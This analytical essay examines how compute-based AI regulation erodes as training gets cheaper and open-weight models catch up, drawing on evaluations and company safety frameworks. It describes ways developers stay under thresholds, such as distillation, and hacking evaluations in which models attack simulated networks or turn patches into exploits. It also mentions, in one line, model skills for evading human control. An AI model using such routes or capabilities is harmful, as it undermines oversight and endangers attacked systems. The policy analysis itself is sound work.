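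The cost of use is what somebody pays to run a finished model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate compares the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, reaching 75% on the GPQA Diamond science test cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

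The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a new level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

The 13-fold figure therefore reflects cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers, and a model can become cheaper to use even if the compute needed to train it stays the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that earlier estimates of the fall in prices for a given performance ranged from 10- to 1,000-fold a year. The fall is much smaller once the effect of hardware is removed. Tadepalli cites an estimate, based on the prices of open-weight models, that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond falls about 3.2-fold a year.

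### Reaching a capability with less counted compute

Distillation is one such way, since neither the European nor the Californian rules count the teacher's training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data because extra compute like the teacher's can distort the relationship between a model's training compute and its capability, so their sixfold estimate excludes one of the quickest ways to make a copy that is cheap to train.

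In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers have used it to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times the compute in the main training run. Both the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but the total can still be much lower than a main run alone would need. Suppose a capability would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP from the main run alone. With a tenfold gain, a main run of 5 × 10^24 would be enough, and the developer could use almost as much again for reinforcement learning and stay below 10^25.

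Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, and training compute thresholds don't count this computation. A developer can therefore train a smaller model and run it for longer on each question. That is expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day, but much less so for an attacker who needs only a few good answers.

### When a capability slips under a threshold

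Let C_H be the training compute needed for a dangerous capability when it first appears, C the legal threshold, and g the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. After t years, the capability takes C_H / g^t. It reaches the threshold when C_H / g^t = C, so g^t = C_H / C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln(C_H / C) / ln(g)

Suppose a capability first takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3). The compute needed then reaches the threshold after t = ln(5)/ln(3) ≈ 1.46 years, or about 18 months. From then on, a developer can build a new model with the same capability without crossing the threshold, though the original model stays covered.

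If lawmakers raise the threshold to 10^26 in the meantime, C_H / C is 0.5 and t is negative, so new models with the capability are immediately out of scope. Raising the threshold tenfold has the same effect as about 25 months of progress at g = 3.

The best current central estimate of g is probably the sixfold figure from Ho and colleagues, since it covers recent models and a wide range of benchmarks. At that rate, training a model with the capability takes less than 10^25 FLOP after about 11 months. The table shows how much this time depends on g.

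| Yearly gain (g) | Source of the estimate | Time to fall below 10^25 if the capability first took 5 × 10^25 | Time to fall below 10^25 if it first took 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, main training run, 2012–2023 | 26 months | 63 months |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli, pooled | 21 months | 51 months |
| 3 | The worked example | 18 months | 43 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 11 months | 26 months |
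| 9 | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 months | 21 months |

For a given g, the time depends only on the ratio of C_H to C, so a capability that first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train would fall below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP after the times in the third column. At the ends of Ho and colleagues' range, it would never fall below the threshold (g = 1) or would do so in about five months (g = 50).

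These dates mark when a developer with typical methods could first make a cheaper copy. The lag between leading models and open ones shows how long it takes in practice for someone to make one. The dates may also be too late, because C_H is hard to observe. Leading companies train one large model for many purposes, and a particular dangerous capability may have needed only part of the compute they used.

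A threshold that rises with the frontier loses the capability sooner. If the threshold grows by a factor r each year, the formula becomes

t = ln(C_H / C) / (ln(g) + ln(r))

Suppose the capability first appeared in the largest training run of its day. Training runs grow fivefold a year, so a later model that needed the same compute to match it would fall outside Kumar and Manning's tenfold rule after about 17 months. If the compute needed also falls sixfold a year, a new model can have the capability and fall outside the rule after about eight months.

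Lowering a threshold as methods improve works only while regulators can monitor the training runs it covers. *The Closing Window* (2026), which gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for algorithmic progress, warns that developers may eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors. Regulating by compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model. One Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10^22 operations in a year. By the formula, the compute needed for a capability that first took 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall to that level in just under eight years at g = 3 and just under five at g = 6. It would take longer if the savings shrink at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest.

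## How long open and small models take to catch up

Published estimates of the catch-up lag range from about two months to more than a year. Most recent estimates put open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Estimates for hacking ability range from four to seven months. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for help with biological weapons.

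### Calculating a lag

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the usual formula:

gap = D − T

D is the release date of an open-weight model with a certain score. T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reaches the same score on an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September, so Kimi's lag was 64 days. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model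 in December 2026, was 175 days behind.

The measured lag depends on which dates are used. Moonshot had sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and using that date gives a lag of 52 days. Raschka also gives 93 days for 3 December, because no better open model had come out in the meantime and the lag grows by a day each day until one does. An average over all days is therefore longer than the lag on release days.

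On 3 December no open model had matched the score of 368 held by the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, so the lag for that level can't be calculated yet. A capability that open models took three years to match would be missing from the data for those three years.

### Estimates for general ability

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, its researchers found that open models had reached a given score 3.5 months after closed ones on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual lags varied much more. Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model in 2024, while DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, which Epoch counted as a match because the difference was within the margin of error.

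Epoch AI estimated that from January to May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed model. For each day, it counted back to the last time the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher would have raised the average to six months. An earlier estimate put the lag at about three months, but the increase is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because four months is within the earlier estimate's confidence interval and the two averages use different methods.

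Researchers who compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks in 2026 found longer lags. For each benchmark, they measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open model did, usually at intervals of five percentage points. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight whose questions are wholly or partly private. Both gaps had been smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

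Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found the opposite trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match each era's first leading model. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era, but six months is about 70% of 8.5, and three eras are too few to establish a trend. Dborin, in *Prediction*, forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, by Raschka's calculation, the best open model was 93 days behind the frontier.

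In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and closed models since 2023 | 3.5 months |
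| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter test |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public questions | 4–6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private questions | 8–10 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | First leading agent models | 4.8 and 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
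| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts open models 6 to 18 months behind throughout their history, a longer range than most of these estimates.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ even for a single model. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. yaroslavvb, who used a different Artificial Analysis index, matched it with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, which would make the lag two months at most. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, yaroslavvb estimated a lag of 2.2 months and CAISI estimated eight.

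One cause is tuning to benchmarks. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its usefulness. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher, 91.4% to 90.9%. Scores that close to 100% also leave little room to measure a better model's advantage.

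Private tests can underrate open models. Testers often send the questions to an outside company that hosts the model, and a badly configured host can lower the score. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing some of Z.ai's results. Private tests are still probably the better guide to how a model handles an unfamiliar problem. As an informal example, Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they prefer Fable for their daily work.

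Unreleased models also distort the estimates. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that leading laboratories may reach a score well before they release a model that achieves it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, and they estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. Adding 114 days to a four-month lag would give almost eight months from the end of training to the first open match.

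Which closed model an open one has to match depends on the score used. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison. By that score, the lag would be measured from the release of Opus 5.5 instead of Fable 5.1.

### Models that run on one gaming card

The largest open models need a rack of expensive chips. In August 2025, Epoch AI asked how far behind the frontier a model is if it fits on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500.

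The RTX 5090's memory limits the size of the model it can run. The card has about 30 gigabytes, and the researchers set aside roughly 9 for the text being processed and other overheads. A compressed model takes up a little over half a byte per parameter, so the largest that fits has about 40 billion parameters. The researchers then drew one trend line through the best models of that size and another through the best models of any size, and measured the average time gap between them.

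| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's main index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one point less than OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. Small models lagged longest on LM Arena, where users judge the answers to their own questions. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. But small models were gaining about 125 points a year there, while the frontier gained 80, so the gap was closing.

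These models answer questions well, but the estimate is of little use for judging long tasks. It is based on handling about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and some reasoning models already wrote 20,000 in a single answer. Longer texts leave less memory for the model itself.

### Matching the leaders with less than 10^25 FLOP

A short lag matters more if the model that catches up also falls below the compute threshold, and Epoch AI's data include such a case. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It scored 150.0 on Epoch's index and was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure Epoch's researchers label speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later, scored 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Its estimated training compute was 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh as much. These estimates put GPT-5 well above the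 EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and Kimi K2.5 below it.

Better training methods alone would not have closed that gap so quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an elevenfold reduction takes about 16 months. Distillation could explain part of the difference. OpenAI may also have used more compute than GPT-5's score required.

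DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was trained with an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so close to the EU threshold that the true figure could be on either side. Two years earlier, Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B. The leading open models of 2024 were thus more likely to exceed a compute threshold than some of their more capable successors.

### Hacking ability

General indexes combine mathematics, science and programming, so a model can match the leading models overall and still be far behind at something dangerous. Hacking is the best-measured dangerous capability because testers can score attempts automatically and safely on simulated systems.

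The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models this way since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI used two kinds of test, one of which was a set of 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind.

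The other kind of test simulated a whole computer network, which the model had to attack without human help. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight than the results on separate tasks because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show whether a model could break into a well-guarded company.

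The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and a little over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Other measurements agree fairly well. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which also implies a lag of four months. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long a task would take a human expert. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

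A short lag in general ability doesn't guarantee a short lag in hacking. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July 2026. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it "significantly below" the latest frontier models at hacking. It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

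Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better, although Moonshot tried to limit its hacking ability. The company removed hacking-related data from the model's training but kept its general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. No open model had reached that level before.

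AISI concluded that the lag had stayed about the same while freely available models had become more capable. Moonshot's aim has the same weakness as a definition tied to the frontier, because a model can be as good at hacking as the best closed model of five months ago without extending the frontier. Anyone can now download such a model.

### Where nobody has measured the lag

There is little evidence on how far open models lag in biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered them more often, and in more detail, than American models did. But the testers didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the results describe the model's safeguards rather than its ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and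 Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. The estimate of a few months covers both fields together, and it is the closest these evaluations come to measuring the lag in biology.

There also seems to be no published lag for help with chemical weapons or for the skills a model would need to evade human control. Using the figure for hacking would be risky, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its tests. Hacking is close to programming, which every developer tries to improve. Advice on growing a pathogen depends on specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out of the training data, and on practical details that are hard to test without a laboratory. The lag for such advice could therefore be longer, or it could be shorter if most of the necessary knowledge is in ordinary scientific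 papers.

### What could lengthen the lag

Chips are the most obvious constraint. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, and American export controls limit which chips they can buy. Mertens and colleagues found that performance at the frontier depends mostly on training compute, so a lasting shortage should slow these companies down. So far the effect is hard to see in the lags. Interconnects calls it remarkable that the gap has stayed so stable although open developers have far smaller budgets. Kimi K2.5 shows how much a developer can do with a modest training run, but if the leaders' training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the difference will get harder to make up.

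Restrictions on distillation could matter as much. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the accusation to Kimi K3's poor hacking results. The link is plausible because a closed model with strong safeguards refuses many requests for help with hacking, so a student model can learn little about hacking from its answers. If this explanation is right, blocking suspicious customers would also lengthen the lag in general ability. But the explanation doesn't account for how Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 a few months later.

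Leading companies can also withhold their best models. Competitors then can't train on the outputs of those models or learn from them that a certain capability is possible. Withholding could even shorten published estimates of the lag, because they count from the release date.

According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), another advantage of closed developers is that they train on feedback from their own users. Open developers may also stop publishing their models. Alibaba, which releases many open-weight models, offers its larger Qwen3-Max only through its own service.

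### The measured lags and a 12-month window

Under the Frontier Model Forum's test, a model that matches an earlier one after a lag of L months stays in scope for 12 − L months. The table applies this rule to the estimates of that lag.

| Estimate | Lag (L) | Time in scope (12 − L) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, Raschka | 2 months | 10 months |
| General ability, public questions | 4–6 months | 6–8 months |
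| General ability, private questions | 8–10 months | 2–4 months |
| Hacking, AISI | 4–7 months | 5–8 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | 6–7 months | 5–6 months |
| Models on one gaming card, Epoch AI | 6–12 months | 0–6 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4, Epoch AI | 14 months | None |

At these speeds, the first open model to match a leading model is usually in scope on the day it comes out, so a duty to test it before release would apply. Any duty to monitor it would lapse within months, even though people would still be using their copies. Later open models with the same ability would be in scope for less time, or not at all.

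A rule that covers only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced would stop covering a model much sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on 3 December 2026, a month after Moonshot published its weights, while the leading model scored 368.

A 12-month window covers small models least well, although they are the easiest to run without supervision. The window would have to last 18 to 24 months to cover, for a full year, the first model that matches a frontier model and runs on a gaming graphics card.

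## Whether a capability stays dangerous once it is common

The measured lags show how soon a cheap model that matches a dangerous one falls outside a moving definition, but not whether anyone is worse off as a result. A developer may argue that a model gives attackers nothing new if many other models can already do the same things. If the developer is right, a definition that excludes common capabilities loses very little. The argument against moving definitions then fails, because its last two premises are that the danger lasts and that a model outside the definition loses protections worth having.

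### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. To assess it, they propose that researchers identify the threat and who poses it, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, and gather evidence of the risk the models add. Researchers should then assess how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state their assumptions.

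Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Researchers can show, for instance, that an open model gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the model adds to the risk only if a would-be attacker couldn't find the same information online. Two experiments available at the time had found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet for finding the information needed for a biological attack.

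They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and no criminals were known to have succeeded with an open model. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models ran on a laptop or a phone.

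The image case shows that a capability can be common and still do harm. By 2024 so many people had the software that Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to stop the models from spreading. They recommended acting against versions tailored for abuse and against the sites that distribute the images. One more such model would have added little marginal risk, but the images were still harming people. An estimate of marginal risk helps a regulator decide whether to restrict one more model, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the capability is.

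The low rating for software flaws also rested on Kapoor and colleagues' explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption now looks doubtful. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

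### Choosing what to compare with

The practical case for looking at marginal risk is that safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, but don't stop an attacker who can download an equivalent model for free. Tse and colleagues therefore consider the added risk minimal when an open model only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. They would base a developer's duties on how its open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at the same level would get standard tests, and one well below it would get simplified tests and industry self-governance.

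This turns marginal risk into a rule that compares a model with the frontier, but a model well below the frontier can still add risk. Suppose the only models that can help with a weapon are closed and refuse to do so. The first open model with half their skill may add a great deal of risk, because an attacker can use it. The useful comparison is with the best help an attacker can get, which may be much worse than the best model in existence. Tse and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they write that a comparison on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm an open model could later cause.

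Most definitions that move with the frontier leave out narrow biology models, but such a model's marginal risk is high if nothing else can do what it does.

### The creeping baseline

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing each model with those already available can be useful but warns against relying on it. A company can quickly withdraw a closed model but not open weights, so every open release permanently raises the baseline for the next one. The paper calls this a "slippery slope" that could easily lead to exponential growth in risk.

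In an invented example, a country faces a 2% risk each year of a catastrophic attack. Developers release ten open models in turn, each slightly more capable than the last, and each adds one percentage point to that risk. The regulator flags any release that adds more than two points.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
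| 1 | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 5% | 1 point | 3 points, flagged |
| 10 | 12% | 1 point | 10 points, flagged |

If the regulator compares each release with the previous one, it never flags anything, and the yearly risk rises from 2% to 12%. If the risk then stays at 12% for a decade, the chance of at least one attack in that time is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%, compared with about 18% at the original 2%. A regulator that measures every increase from the original 2% flags the third release. If it blocks that release and all later ones, the yearly risk stays at 4% and the ten-year chance is about a third.

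Each developer in the example can truthfully say that its own model added only one point, so nobody is held responsible for the other nine. This happens only because each model is a little better than the last. If the eleventh model merely equalled the tenth, it would add nothing, but the fixed baseline would still flag it. Blocking it would do no good, since people would already have copies of the tenth. A fixed baseline therefore prevents the most harm when regulators apply it from the beginning, and it is hardest to justify to a developer who arrives after everyone else.

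Counting accumulated change can limit the creep. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares earlier and later versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, quotes a rule that calls for a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements have built up. Many small steps can together trigger such a rule, even if none would alone.

Another way is to leave AI out of the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with an estimate of the risk in a world without language models, based on how often harmful events have happened, past cases and expert opinion. It then estimates how much risk the models add. New models don't change the starting point. California's SB 53 uses a similar baseline for information.

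A baseline fixed at a past date has problems of its own. Researchers usually measure how much a model helps by comparing volunteers who have it with a control group who don't. Giving the control group only the tools of an earlier year gets harder as search engines and office software come with AI built in. Defences also improve, so a baseline from the past may overstate the present danger. A regulator could update the baseline to include better defences but not other AI models. That would fit the approach of Anderljung and colleagues, under which a model can stop meeting the definition when society gets better at protecting itself.

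### What AI companies compare their models with

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify which capabilities trigger extra safeguards. Several include a version of the marginal risk test, and the wording changed substantially in 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares models with the tools available at a fixed date. The company tracks a capability closely only if it could lead to "net new" harm, meaning harm that nobody could cause with existing tools and without frontier AI. The framework's example of existing tools is those available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat, beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Later chatbots don't change that baseline, so a model stays at the High level however many other models can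 give the same help.

At a later stage, when OpenAI decides on safeguards, its safety advisory group takes into account the risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same threshold. A separate clause on marginal risk lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

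The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is weak when the comparison is with an open model. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so almost any filter on a closed model is more protective. That leaves the judgment about overall risk as the real limit. This judgment has the same flaw as the invented example, because each small relaxation adds little to a baseline that other companies have already raised.

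OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to show how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. Its lowest level for hacking covers help "equivalent to publicly available resources" but sets no baseline date. If those resources include open-weight models, the level covers more powerful help each time a better open model comes out.

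OpenAI has since announced a revision of its safety rules, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links to models approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes wider monitoring during training and stricter isolation of the computers used for research, but doesn't mention the 2021 baseline or the clause on rivals.

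Meta's earlier framework used the strictest form of the test, setting its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under that test, a capability could stop counting as dangerous as soon as a rival model offered the same help. In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* made "substantially contribute to" the main standard, which requires only that the model be a material factor, so more models can reach the thresholds. Meta also relaxed its response to models that reach them. At the critical level, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

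Meta's definitions still contain traces of the moving baseline. Like OpenAI, Meta requires that a harm be net new, and it compares the harm with a world without general-purpose AI. But its definition of an uplift study, the experiment that measures how much a model helps people, lets the control group use existing AI models. As those models improve, a new model would appear to add less, even if the harm on Meta's list stayed the same.

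Meta also changed which of its models the framework covers. The old definition covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones. The new one includes any new model likely to equal or surpass one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. A cheap model that matches a dangerous predecessor therefore stays in scope however far the frontier has moved. The rule binds only Meta, and it works only if Meta recognised the danger in the earlier model.

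The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company also publishes risk reports every three to six months. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports are meant to be candid about models that are dangerous in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from rivals' models. Reporting both the absolute and the added risk would let outsiders see the baseline risk rise, though it wouldn't stop the rise.

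### Buying time to adapt

Some researchers accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and conclude that society should prepare for them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which systems developers build and how they spread gets less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks good uses. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. To limit the harm from attacks on a hospital's computers, for example, police might deter the attackers, the hospital might fix the flaw they rely on, and backups might let it reopen the same day.

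Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that as training gets cheaper, rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, have to cover more and more people, while rules aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few enormous training runs. She compares the fixed-capability approach to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

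The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that keeping nuclear weapons scarce has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. The essay follows a line of argument associated with Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan, who would rather make society resilient than try to restrict access to AI capabilities. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* also considers verification modelled on nuclear inspections insufficient, because nobody can detect misuse of a model that runs on its user's own hardware.

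Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, she suggests training the companies that run power grids and water systems, building new capabilities into defensive software and planning for recovery. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease.

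Governments and companies can give defenders more time by delaying open releases or by spotting a dangerous capability sooner. Suppose testers recognise a dangerous skill two months before the first model with it comes out, and open models catch up five months after its release. Defenders then have seven months to prepare, instead of the five they would have had if testers had missed the skill until release.

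This strengthens the case for frontier-indexed definitions, since covering the first model with a capability can trigger the warning. But the laws described so far place duties on AI developers, so by themselves they don't require a water company to prepare. Toner also wrote that a capability often takes only a couple of years to go from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a good gaming chip. For hacking, the measured lag between the best closed and open models is four to seven months.

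### Software flaws and pathogens

Adaptation works best when a defence removes the weakness itself. Once a software company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, an AI model's ability to find that flaw no longer helps attackers. The company can use the same models as criminals to find flaws, and it has better access to its own systems. Each fix is easy to copy, so a single discovery can protect millions of computers.

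Attackers still have advantages. As Kapoor and colleagues note, an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Many organisations also install updates late. Epoch AI found that an open model could turn published fixes into working attacks before users had received them, so even a fix can help an attacker during the delay. Adaptation in software therefore depends less on finding flaws than on how fast the slowest users update.

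Defences against biological attacks can't be updated like software. A new vaccine must be developed, tested, manufactured and given to each person separately, and an attacker who changes the pathogen may force the defenders to start again. OpenAI's framework says that a model able to help an expert create a novel, highly dangerous pathogen could lead to millions of deaths, "with few available societal safeguards". Toner's suggestions for biology are mostly large public programmes that would take years, so a buffer of several months could run out before they had properly begun.

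Some biological defences are faster because they don't depend on knowing the pathogen. An attacker needs materials and a laboratory as well as advice, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders. Kapoor and colleagues thought that defences might be stronger at these later steps, since information might not be the main barrier. If screening were reliable and covered every supplier, a model's advice would be much less useful to an attacker. Without such screening, advice that is dangerous in 2026 will probably still be dangerous when a model running on a laptop can give it.

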